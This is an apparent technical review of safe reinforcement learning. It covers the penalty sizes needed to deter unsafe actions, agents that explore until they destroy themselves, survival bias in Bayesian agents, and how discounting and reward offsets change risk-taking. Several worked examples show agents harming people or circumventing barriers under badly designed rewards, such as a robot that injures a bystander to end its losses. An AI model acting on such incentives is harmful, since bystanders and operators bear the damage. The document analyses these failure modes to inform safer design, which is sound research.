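Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s₀ and receives a reward of −1 for each move. One action takes it to s₂, from which it moves on to the goal, s₃. The other takes it straight to the unsafe state, s₁. Without randomness, the safe route has a return of −2. If entering s₁ also gives a reward of −1, the optimal policy goes there, because its return is −1. Only a reward below −2 for entering s₁ makes the safe route optimal. The formula gives the same threshold, with r_min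 = −1, r_max = 0, a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1.

A reward of zero for entering s₁ would make matters worse, and the formula doesn't certify zero in any environment, because r_min − r_max can't be positive. But zero can satisfy Lemma 3.1 if ordinary rewards are high enough. The results differ because they make different assumptions about the rewards a safe agent can still collect. In the setting of Thomas and colleagues, a safe agent collects rewards forever, so ending early forfeits a lot of reward. In *ROSARL*, reaching the goal ends the agent's rewards just as an accident does, so an agent that takes the unsafe exit gives up little.

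### Whether the threshold is exact

In Theorem 1, Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that the optimal policy is (i) safe for all task rewards if the reward for unsafe endings is below the Minmax penalty, and (ii) unsafe for all task rewards if it is above. Part (ii), which would make the formula for the penalty an exact dividing line, is false.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors, one leading to the goal and the other to an unsafe state, and rewards can range from −1 to 0. The diameter and the controllability are both 1, so the Minmax penalty is −1. But a milder penalty of −0.5 is enough here. If the reward for reaching the goal is 0, the optimal policy takes the door to the goal, because 0 is greater than −0.5.

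Even a weaker version of part (ii), saying only that a milder penalty is unsafe for some task rewards, fails in the four-state chain once moves can go wrong. Suppose each action in s₀ has a 25% chance of producing the other action's result, and the move from s₂ to the goal fails 25% of the time. The diameter is still 2, but the controllability falls to 0.5, so the formula gives −4. Comparing the returns of the two actions shows that the safer one is optimal whenever the reward for entering s₁ is below about −2.33. With the least favourable task rewards between −1 and 0, this threshold is about −2.83. A reward of −3 is therefore enough, although the formula requires a reward below −4.

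A later poster from the same group, also titled *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), claims less. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works for all task rewards, and proves only that this penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in every case.

### A termination reward without a number

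Sun and colleagues do not specify how large the penalty must be. Proposition 1, their result on enforcing a cost limit by early termination, requires a sufficiently small termination reward rₑ.

The proof in their appendix indicates what the figure would be. A policy that stays within the limit earns the same with or without early termination. A policy that exceeds it keeps the rewards collected up to the violation and then receives rₑ. Obeying the limit is therefore optimal if

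rₑ < (best return within the limit) − (best total before a violation)

The threshold for the termination reward rₑ can be above or below zero, even within one maze. In a navigation task that Sun and colleagues use, the agent has 32 steps, loses 0.1 for each ordinary step and receives 30 for each step it spends at the target, while lava blocks part of the way. If the agent can reach the target safely in 20 steps, avoiding the lava earns it more than 300. Walking into the lava before reaching the target gives it only step penalties, so a termination reward of 0 is low enough. Suppose instead that the target were too far away to reach in time. An agent that avoided the lava would lose 3.2 in total, while one that walked into it after 8 steps would lose only 0.8 in step penalties, so rₑ would have to be below −2.4.

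### The price of a penalty

All these bounds require knowledge of the environment. Lemma 3.1 requires the longest delay between an unsafe action and a violation, and the Minmax formula requires the duration and risk of every policy. Massiani and colleagues concede that a designer often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and offer their formula mainly as a guide to what makes that penalty larger or smaller.

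In practice, researchers use estimates instead. Thomas and colleagues take r_min and r_max from the rewards their agent has received so far, and use a fixed delay of 10 steps, which worked slightly better than 5. If the true delay is longer, the guarantee no longer applies. The algorithm in the 2023 *ROSARL* paper records the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated for any state, and uses the difference between them as the penalty. This difference can stand in for the diameter because receiving the lowest reward throughout the longest task gives roughly the lowest value, and receiving the highest reward throughout gives roughly the highest. The algorithm sets controllability to 1. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep the rule and recommend it because it adds no settings for the designer to tune. But the 2023 algorithm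 starts its records at 0, so the agent begins with something close to a plain zero-reward state, and the penalty grows only as the agent learns the task's value.

Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Their theory sets no upper limit, so a designer could skip the calculation and choose an enormous penalty, but they advise against this because a very large penalty can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem hard to solve. An agent that has to fit a single function to values between 100 and −15,000 can easily misjudge the small differences between ordinary actions. Thomas and colleagues found in their experiments that harsher penalties slowed learning, as did Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

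An enormous penalty can keep even an agent that learns perfectly from doing useful work if the agent can't avoid all risk. Suppose a delivery robot has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody on each trip, however carefully it drives. A penalty of a billion then reduces its expected reward by 1,000 per trip. If each delivery earns a reward of 10, the optimal policy is never to leave the depot.

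## The case that trial and error teaches the danger too late

A penalty of a billion keeps the delivery robot in its depot only if the robot already knows about the penalty. The calculations so far are for an agent that knows where its actions lead. A robot that has to learn this by trial and error gets no information from the penalty, whether it is 10 or a billion, until it first injures somebody.

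On this view, the size of the loss does not matter for an agent with only one life, because the agent learns nothing it can use from entering a zero-reward state. If its program keeps running there, it may work out from the endless zeros which action was the mistake, but no later action can change its reward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to lasting high reward and another to disaster, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trying an action risks disaster, but ignoring it may mean missing the high reward. Always going left fails if heaven is on the right, and a coin toss ends in hell half the time. Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee high reward in this problem.

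### How risks add up over one life

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the probability that an agent without resets is still out of irreversible states after t steps. If ε is its risk of entering one at a given step, the probability is the product

(1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − εₜ₋₁)

With a constant risk of 0.1% per step, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000. *REVERSAL-BENCH* goes too far in concluding that an agent inevitably ends up in an irreversible state if it can't avoid the hazards completely, because the risk may fall as the agent learns. The agent has some chance of surviving forever if the risks at each step, all below 100%, add up to a finite total. For example, it has a 50% chance if the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, but no chance if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their total grows without limit.

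An agent with one life can survive trial and error if it reduces its dangerous experiments fast enough, but it may then stop learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. Its experiments become rarer but never stop, and if each carries a 1% risk of death, one will eventually kill it. If it explored with probability 1/t² instead, it would almost certainly stop after finitely many experiments, and might never discover the best way to behave.

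### A lenient standard for learners

Asymptotic optimality is a precise form of the requirement that an agent eventually learn to act well. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each value is divided by the total remaining discount weight, so a reward of 1 forever has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a program can calculate), the gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value from its current position goes to 0 with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over all steps so far go to 0.

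Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 two-thirds of the time and another gives it one-third of the time. An agent pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the better one otherwise. It meets the weak standard in this environment because the share of its pulls that are mistakes approaches zero, but it fails the strong standard because each new mistake loses as much expected reward as the last.

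A trapped agent meets both standards, since nothing better is possible from where it is. According to the 2019 paper, this is true even of an agent that destroys itself on its first step. Regret is a stricter measure, which compares the agent's total reward with that of the best policy from the beginning. In the running example, an agent that takes the harmful action at once earns 10 in total. The best policy over 1,000 steps takes the safe action 999 times and then the harmful one, earning 1,009. The agent's regret is therefore 999, and it grows by 1 with every further step. Because regret counts the fatal mistake, no agent can guarantee low regret in environments with traps.

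Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it significant that meeting even the lenient standard, which doesn't penalize an agent for falling into a trap, leads agents into traps.

### Why the agent has to try everything

Their argument depends on what they call the No Heaven Assumption, which is that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't repeatedly receive nearly the maximum for almost all of its effective horizon. The running example satisfies this assumption because, if its rewards are rescaled so that the 10 becomes 1, a lifetime of safe rewards is worth only 0.1.

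Under this assumption, they prove the Try Everything Lemma. The lemma covers any situation that a program can recognize from the agent's history, such as standing at the edge of the pier, and any computable way of behaving for some number of steps. If the situation arises infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will respond to it with that behavior infinitely often.

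The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the pier but drives towards the edge exactly three times in its life. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the fourth attempt, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it receives the same observations and rewards in both worlds and acts the same way. In the second world, a fourth attempt would be worth 1 every time the agent is at the pier, while its actual policy is worth less by some margin that doesn't vanish. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, but that world is computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there.

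The three earlier attempts do not affect this argument, even if the robot lost a wheel in each one. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out on a great deal.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

An agent that tries everything will try any action that would destroy it. Theorem 1 makes this precise for any event. Under the same assumptions, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognizable situation in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent then follows that course infinitely often. Its chance of avoiding the event through n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows.

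If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either destroys itself or loses every recognizable opportunity to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost a great deal of ordinary capacity. They allow different definitions of destruction, including entering a zero state.

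The owner may sometimes want incapacitation, such as a fence along the pier to keep the robot from drowning. But the lemma also applies to every recognizable way of attacking the fence, so the fence would have to withstand them all.

The theorem also applies to the harm itself. In the running example, an agent that has never taken the harmful action is still in state s and can take it at any step. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent that starts in s without knowing its environment will therefore eventually take the harmful action, with probability 1. This holds even at γ = 0.9999, where the safe rewards are worth 10,000 and the optimal policy never gives them up for 10.

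Theorem 2 gives a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the event happens or it stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of all steps. Such an agent might survive by visiting the pier less and less often.

One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion would be to give safe actions the highest possible reward. A lifetime of safe actions would then be a "heaven", with maximum reward throughout, and an agent that recognized this could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues reply that this would basically amount to freezing the agent's policy, and that their results hold for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even where a heaven exists.

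The theorem has more serious limits. It doesn't specify when the fatal attempt will happen, so the attempt could come after ten steps or ten billion. It also applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and according to the 2019 paper, no computable agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all of those environments. A robot whose designer has reliably told it that the harmful action ends all reward doesn't need to test the claim.

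In a small experiment, Cohen and colleagues placed approximate versions of these agents in a 10 × 10 grid with dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, which is far worse than a zero-reward state. The agents' models included the possibility of traps from the start, yet the agents explored until they fell into one. An agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better.

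The −30 failed to deter these agents because of how they explore. Inq, the agent from the 2019 paper, chooses its exploratory actions by how much it expects to learn from them, without considering the rewards it might lose. Another of the agents uses Thompson sampling, which Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) analyse in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent draws one possible environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and behaves for a while as if that environment were the true one. If that environment has a dispenser where there is really a trap, the agent heads for the trap. Leike and colleagues had already warned that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even forces it to explore them in case they contain treasure.

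### Bayesian agents that stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to agents that are not asymptotically optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities with each observation. It maximizes its expected return under its current beliefs, so it explores only when it expects exploring to increase that return.

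Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a γ of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible i, which is 1/4 for i = 0.

Always taking action 0 is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it finds a reward of 1 that lasts forever, which is worth 1. Otherwise it earns nothing on that step and 1/2 on every later one, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The experiment is therefore worth

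0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so it pays to explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, and no amount of waiting changes that. In fact, an attempt pays only if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of success, and a failure at step 8 or later already rules that out. If action 1 starts paying at step 200, the agent never finds out and forgoes half of the available reward forever. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal, and the destruction theorems don't apply to it.

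Here a failed attempt loses the agent only one step's reward. If failure led to a zero state instead, the attempt's value would equal its chance of success, so trying would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 1 in 2. The size of the loss therefore affects a Bayesian agent's choice even before it has any experience of the danger. Cohen and colleagues accordingly consider it reasonable that AIXI, which is Bayes-optimal, may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

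An agent that can't safely learn about the danger by trial and error has to rely on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, as long as AIXI expects more than some small value δ from following it. The prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends it to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, as soon as it deviates. If δ is 0.1, the agent believes in this hell with a probability of about 91%. On a scale from 0 to 1, deviating is then worth at most 0.091, so the agent keeps following the policy if it is worth more than 0.1.

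Because the agent never deviates from its policy, it never sees evidence against hell, and its belief in hell stays at 91%. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. It shows that a zero-reward state can deter an agent even if the state doesn't exist. But the belief deters every kind of deviation. If the chosen policy takes the delivery robot across the playground, this belief keeps the robot from switching to the road. The agent deviates only when it expects so little reward from the policy that it has almost nothing to lose.

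Leike and Hutter suggest extra exploration as one remedy for bad priors. But an agent that explores enough to become asymptotically optimal is again subject to the destruction theorems.

### Survival as evidence of safety

A Bayesian agent's estimate of its risk of death can also fall for a reason unrelated to the actual risk. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if the agent can't die in it, and risky otherwise. For each risky environment, they construct a safe counterpart by removing the chance of death and scaling up the probabilities of the remaining observations and rewards to sum to 1. An agent that gives both versions some probability has to use the evidence to judge which one it is in.

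Surviving a dangerous step is slightly more probable in the safe counterpart than in the risky environment, so each survival shifts the agent's belief towards the safe counterpart. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Theorem 10 states that while the agent lives, the ratio of its belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe counterpart never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk. Near misses don't raise the ratio, because they occur in the same proportions in the safe counterpart.

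Suppose each crossing of the playground carries a 10% risk of ending the robot's life, and the robot starts out 99% sure of this and 1% sure that crossing is harmless. Every crossing it survives multiplies the odds that crossing is dangerous by 0.9. Its belief in the danger falls to 34% after 50 crossings and 0.26% after 100. At that point the robot puts the risk of the next crossing at about 0.03%, though the true risk is still 10%.

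With γ = 0.95, such a robot would at first take the short cut if it gave three times as much reward as the road. After 100 lucky crossings, the robot would take the short cut for 1% more reward.

The chance of surviving 100 such crossings is about 1 in 38,000, so very few robots would get that far. If the initial belief is accurate for a group of 100,000 robots, crossing is dangerous for 99,000 of them and harmless for 1,000. About 3 of the 99,000 survive, as do all of the other 1,000. Almost every survivor is therefore right to conclude that crossing is safe. The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is wrong for the few survivors still in danger, which puts them and the people near them at risk.

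Theorems 9 and 11 concern the long run. Theorem 9 shows that in a safe computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0, as it should. Theorem 11 shows that the estimate also goes to 0 in a risky computable environment, whatever actions AIXI takes, even if the true chance of death doesn't. AIXI's predictions approach those of the environment's safe counterpart, and their total expected squared error is bounded by a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that counterpart. But if the true risk stays at 10%, the probability of surviving t steps is 0.9ᵗ, so almost no agent survives into the long run. Theorem 10 matters more for real agents because it applies at every step.

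These theorems concern only the path the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff, where standing back always produces the same observation and reward and jumping is always fatal. An agent that never jumps sees what it would see if jumping were harmless, so nothing it experiences changes its belief that jumping may kill it. It becomes certain that it will go on living, but not that it would survive any action it could take.

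A zero-reward state can deter an agent for its whole life, even if the agent never enters it, as long as the agent believed in the danger from the start and never tests it. The deterrent wears off when the agent takes the risk anyway, perhaps because the chance of death was small or the reward was high, and survives.

Theorems 10 and 11 assume that the agent considers the safe counterpart possible. This hardly restricts AIXI, but a designer can keep a simpler agent from losing its fear in this way by leaving that possibility out of its model. Researchers also disagree about what it means when probabilities add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues define the shortfall as the chance of death, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly treats it as the probability that the sequence of observations ends. Wyeth and Hutter see no strong argument that the shortfall tends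 to match a real chance of death, and consider it just as natural to treat it as ignorance, since some of the models stop making predictions. On that reading, Theorem 11 shows only that AIXI comes to expect its predictions to continue. The playground example doesn't depend on this dispute, because it uses ordinary probabilities that add up to 1.

### What resets supply

The obvious reply is that agents in training get many attempts. In the experiments of *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), an agent keeps everything it has learned after a reset and can use it in later attempts. Resets also keep the risk from building up over a single long run. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of entering the zero-reward state, a 100-step episode has about a 10% chance of ending there, and the next episode starts afresh.

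Resets also remove the bias towards believing in safety, because the agent can observe its own deaths. A robot that makes 1,000 simulated crossings at a 10% risk will die about 100 times, and it can estimate the risk from that count. But in the resetting experiments, being moved back to the start doesn't change the agent's value estimates, so the algorithm has to record separately that the fatal step ended all future reward. The number of deaths needed to learn the danger depends on the algorithm.

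Deaths in training can teach an agent only about dangers that occur there. If a danger kills the agent in one episode out of 10,000 and training lasts 1,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that the agent never meets it. After deployment the agent has only one life, so a death then comes too late for it to learn from. And if a robot trains around people and injures someone, resetting the robot doesn't undo the injury.

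### What ergodicity buys

Much theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity. Leike and colleagues use a related condition called recoverability. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for a long time and then switches to the optimal one. In a recoverable environment, the value it has lost compared with an agent that always behaved optimally goes to 0 as the switch gets later.

A much better guarantee holds if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some mild conditions. An agent whose expected gap to the optimal value goes to 0 then provably has a regret per step that also goes to 0. In the long run, it does as well on average as if it had known the environment from the beginning. This result applies to Thompson sampling.

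The condition is demanding when γ is constant. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to get back from a far corner to a place where it earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, its value in the corner is 88% lower than at that place, whether it has taken ten steps or a million. An environment may therefore fail the condition even if the robot can always find its way back. The loss shrinks only if the robot gives more weight to distant rewards over time.

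In the running example, the zero state violates recoverability under any form of discounting, because the agent cannot leave it. Without recoverability, even an agent with nothing left to learn can have regret that grows at every step, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy is to take the 10 and enter the zero state, after which the agent's regret grows by one point at each step.

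Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption of ergodicity with the common assumption that random noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise is different, but one that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically when that assumption is false, because ergodicity rules out catastrophe.

They also describe how someone can make the assumption nearly true. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not its neck, and they do this for years, until the child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. A designer could do the same for a robot by fencing off the pier and keeping people out of the yard. The robot could then learn from its mistakes, but only from those that are possible in the yard.

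## How discounting and the zero point of reward set the size of the loss

Suppose the robot leaves the fenced yard knowing exactly which actions end all reward. Whether this knowledge deters it from those actions depends on how much it expects to lose. The discount factor determines how much future reward counts, and the zero point of the reward scale determines whether receiving zero from then on is worse than continuing. Designers often choose both for reasons unrelated to safety.

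### As γ approaches 1

By the break-even condition, a certain and permanent zero outweighs any single gain g larger than the safe reward r when the discount factor γ is above 1 − r/g. If the safe reward is 1, deterring a gain of a million requires a γ above 0.999999. For agents that maximize the average reward per step, as those of Turner and colleagues do, the zero outweighs a single finite gain of any size.

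An agent that takes a 1% risk of entering the zero state at every step is certain to enter it eventually, so its long-run average reward is 0 however much it earned before. An average-reward agent would therefore prefer any safe option with a positive average reward, and would refuse the small repeated risks that an agent with a γ of 0.95 accepts.

But the agent may still accept a one-time gamble if winning permanently raises its reward. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example. Its tasks are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there". An agent meets the requirement if it visits certain "accepting" states infinitely often, and the usual approach gives it a reward of 1 for each visit. In the example, action A always leads to an accepting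 state that the agent revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a sink, which is a zero state.

Counted from the first visit, A is worth 1/(1−γ²) and B is worth α/(1−γ). The gamble is therefore the better choice when

α > 1/(1+γ)

At γ = 0.5, the agent gambles only if its chance of winning exceeds 67%. At γ = 0.99, 50.3% is enough. As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls to 1/2, because A's average reward is 1/2 and B's is 1 with probability α. (A caption in the paper gives 1/2 as the threshold for every γ, but this is true only in the limit.) Raising γ makes the agent more willing to gamble, so short-sightedness can't be the cause of what Voloshin and colleagues call "catastrophic myopic behavior". A higher γ increases both the future reward the agent could lose and the future reward it could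 win.

This happens because an agent that maximizes expected return is neutral about risk. Suppose the agent can repeatedly bet its whole future, with a 51% chance each time of doubling its reward per step and a 49% chance of entering the zero state. Each bet raises its expected average reward by 2%, so it accepts them all. After ten bets, it has a 0.12% chance of still earning anything. If it does, it earns 1,024 times as much as before, which is enough to make its expected reward higher than if it had never bet.

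Voloshin and colleagues propose a remedy they call eventual discounting, which applies the discount only at visits to an accepting state. The agent still receives 1 for each visit, but the time between visits no longer reduces its return. A is then worth 1/(1−γ) and B is worth α/(1−γ), so the safe action has the higher value at any γ unless the gamble is certain to succeed. They prove that the resulting policy's chance of success is at most 2N·log(1/γ) below the best possible, where N is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. If N is 5, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points at γ = 0.99 and 1 point at γ = 0.999. The drawback is that speed no longer matters, so a robot that delivers one parcel every thousand steps scores as well as one that delivers a parcel every two steps.

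### When the collapsed state is not quite permanent

The results for average reward depend on the zero-reward state being permanent. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) analyse a decision problem in which the agent can leave that state. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, a low-pressure action gives a guaranteed reward and keeps the environment prosperous. A high-pressure action usually gives a larger reward, but with probability δ it triggers a collapse and gives nothing. The degraded state gives no reward. From there, a low-pressure action restores prosperity with probability ρ, while an agent that keeps choosing the high-pressure action stays there forever.

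They compare a cautious policy, which always uses low pressure, with a risky one, which uses high pressure in the prosperous state and low pressure after a collapse. In one of their settings, the low reward is half the high one and the probability of recovery, ρ, is 20% per step. At γ = 1, which they treat as the long-run average, their formula makes the risky policy optimal when the probability of collapse, δ, is below 14% per step. Just below that limit, the agent spends about 40% of its time in the degraded state and still earns more than it would under the cautious policy. If ρ is only 1%, the agent accepts a collapse risk of almost 1% per step and spends nearly half its time in the degraded state. The degraded state becomes a zero state only at ρ = 0, and the cautious policy is then optimal at γ = 1 for any collapse risk above zero.

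Barfuss and colleagues call a policy safe only if it keeps the environment in the prosperous state in the long run. They stress that optimal and safe policies can still conflict when the agent doesn't discount, which happens in their model because recovery is possible. If collapse is permanent, the conflict comes from discounting. When the recovery probability ρ is 0 and the low reward is half the high one, the largest risk of collapse that the optimal agent accepts per step is (1−γ)/(2−γ), which is 9% at γ = 0.9, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

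They also apply the model to real systems, only as a rough illustration, with one step per year and a γ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the climate, they put the chance of recovery close to zero because the changes last for millennia. The cautious policy is likely to be optimal if business as usual would bring a collapse within about 20 years, and the risky policy if collapse would take 50 years or more (a risk of 2% a year or less). For farmland, which would take about 100 years to collapse and 300 to recover, they find the risky policy very likely to be optimal. For fisheries, the optimal policy depends on the model's other parameters.

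### Owners who drive a species to extinction

Economists had already studied this problem in whales and fish. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), Clark asked when an owner who maximizes discounted profit would earn more by killing off a whole stock than by living off its growth. Extinction can be more profitable if the interest rate exceeds the rate at which the species can grow, even when the owner has no competitors who might take the animals first.

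Suppose an owner has a herd of 1,000 animals, each worth 1, and can remove 50 a year without shrinking it. At an interest rate of 10%, an income of 50 a year is worth 500, so the owner gains more by slaughtering the herd for 1,000. At 2%, the same income is worth 2,500, so the owner gains more by keeping the herd. The two options are equal at 5%, which corresponds to a yearly γ of about 0.95. Extinction is a zero state because the herd yields no more income, and at rates above 5% the owner enters it knowingly. The owner stops before extinction, however, if the last animals become so hard to find that each costs more to catch than it sells for.

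The interest rate alone doesn't always determine whether extinction is optimal. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, consider benefits that are not proportional to the harvest, as when a glut lowers the price. An interest rate above the species' growth potential then makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers species that die out below some minimum number. If the stock is small enough, driving it to extinction is optimal at any discount rate. In the simplest case, the herd is already below the minimum and will disappear whatever the owner does, so even a patient owner has no reason to spare it.

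### Training with a shorter horizon than the designer's own

Even designers who care about the distant future often train with a γ of, say, 0.99 rather than 0.9999, because a high γ makes learning slower and noisier. One standard method computes values by sweeping repeatedly through all the states, and each sweep is only guaranteed to reduce the remaining error to γ times its previous size. Reducing the error to 1% can therefore take 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. If every reward varies independently by the same amount, the variance of the return is 1/(1−γ²) times that of a single reward, or about 5, 50 and 500 times for the same three values. An agent that learns from sampled returns then needs more of them to tell two actions apart.

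A designer may train an agent with a lower γ for reasons unrelated to how much the future matters, but the lower γ still affects the agent's choices. Suppose the designer values the future at γ = 0.999 but trains the agent at 0.99, and the safe reward is 1 per step. Entering a permanent zero-reward state means losing a discounted total of 1,000 at the designer's γ, but only 100 at the agent's. If a harmful action brings a single reward of 200 and then leads to that state, the agent takes it, even though the loss exceeds the reward at the designer's γ.

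This is a good argument for penalties. A penalty of 900 on entering the zero state would restore the difference, and the designer could keep the γ that makes learning easier. But the penalty is a rough fix, because the right size depends on what the agent would otherwise have earned. An agent whose safe reward is 0.05 per step needs a penalty of only 45 to make the same choice as the designer.

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, object to discounting in robotics altogether. They describe it as a mathematical device for keeping endless sums finite, and argue that a robot should minimize its true cost, meaning physical quantities such as time and energy. In their example, a robot starts at position 0 of a line and has to reach position 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, and reaching the goal ends all costs.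 Going straight there costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 in total, while pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step forever, so its total is infinite. At γ = 0.9, however, the discounted cost is 10 for staying by the wall and 11.4 for going to the goal, so the optimal policy is to stay forever. Going to the goal becomes optimal only once γ exceeds about 0.916.

Georgiev and colleagues suggest using the average cost per step instead. But any finite total cost averages to zero over unlimited time, so a route costing 15 and one costing 1,500 would score the same if the robot then stopped for ever. They therefore also analyse a version in which the robot returns to the start after each success and collects a bonus. If the bonus is too small, a low-cost loop that never reaches the goal may score better than a route that does. If it is too large, a shorter but higher-cost route may score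 better because the robot collects the bonus more often.

In the line example, the goal is itself a zero-reward state, and it is the best place for the robot because every other position gives a negative reward. A zero-reward state can therefore attract an agent or deter it.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every policy, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the zero state stays at 0, they can change, and the break-even condition for the running example becomes

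g < (r + cγ)/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.95, raising or lowering every reward outside the zero state by 1 moves the largest gain that the zero state deters by 19 in the same direction. The table shows how these shifts affect the original choice between a safe reward of 1 per step and a single reward of 10 for a harmful action.

| Constant added outside the zero state | Safe policy, γ = 0.95 | Safe policy, γ = 0.99 | Harmful action |
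|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 40 | 200 | 11 |
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 50 | 9.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| −2 | −20 | −100 | 8 |

With the original rewards and γ = 0.95, the safe policy is worth 20 and the harmful one 10. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every ordinary step changes these values to 0 and 9, so the optimal agent takes the harmful action. Comparing only the rewards of ordinary steps would not reveal this difference, because the harmful action's reward is 9 higher than the safe one's in both tasks. Raising γ no longer helps after the subtraction, because the safe reward is 0 at every step. In the last row, raising γ lowers the safe policy's value.

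If the zero state's reward also drops by 1, the harmful action is worth 9 − 19 = −10, and the safe policy is again ahead by 10. But a designer can easily overlook this adjustment if the end of an episode has no reward of its own. For example, a program that subtracts the average reward from every reward to keep the numbers small would leave the terminal value at 0 and weaken the deterrent without anyone intending it.

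Martin and colleagues find the same effect in their theory, and call it surprising that an agent's behaviour depends on the range of its rewards. The value of death stays at 0 when the other rewards change, unless the designer adds an explicit death state and assigns it a reward.

### Negative rewards make the zero state attractive

Theorem 7, which shows that an optimal agent avoids certain death, requires that rewards are never negative. Theorem 8 shows that if all rewards are bounded and negative, an optimal agent that knows its environment takes an action certain to cause immediate death whenever one is available. The fatal action is again worth 0, while every other action has some chance of bringing at least one more negative reward and is therefore worth less than 0. Moving the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 thus changes death from the worst outcome available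 to the agent to the best.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step until it finishes its round, but it is stuck and can't finish. Its operator scraps any robot that injures somebody, and being scrapped would end the robot's losses. At γ = 0.95, carrying on is worth −20, so the robot gains by injuring a bystander even if the injury brings a penalty of 15. At γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth −100, and the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter the robot.

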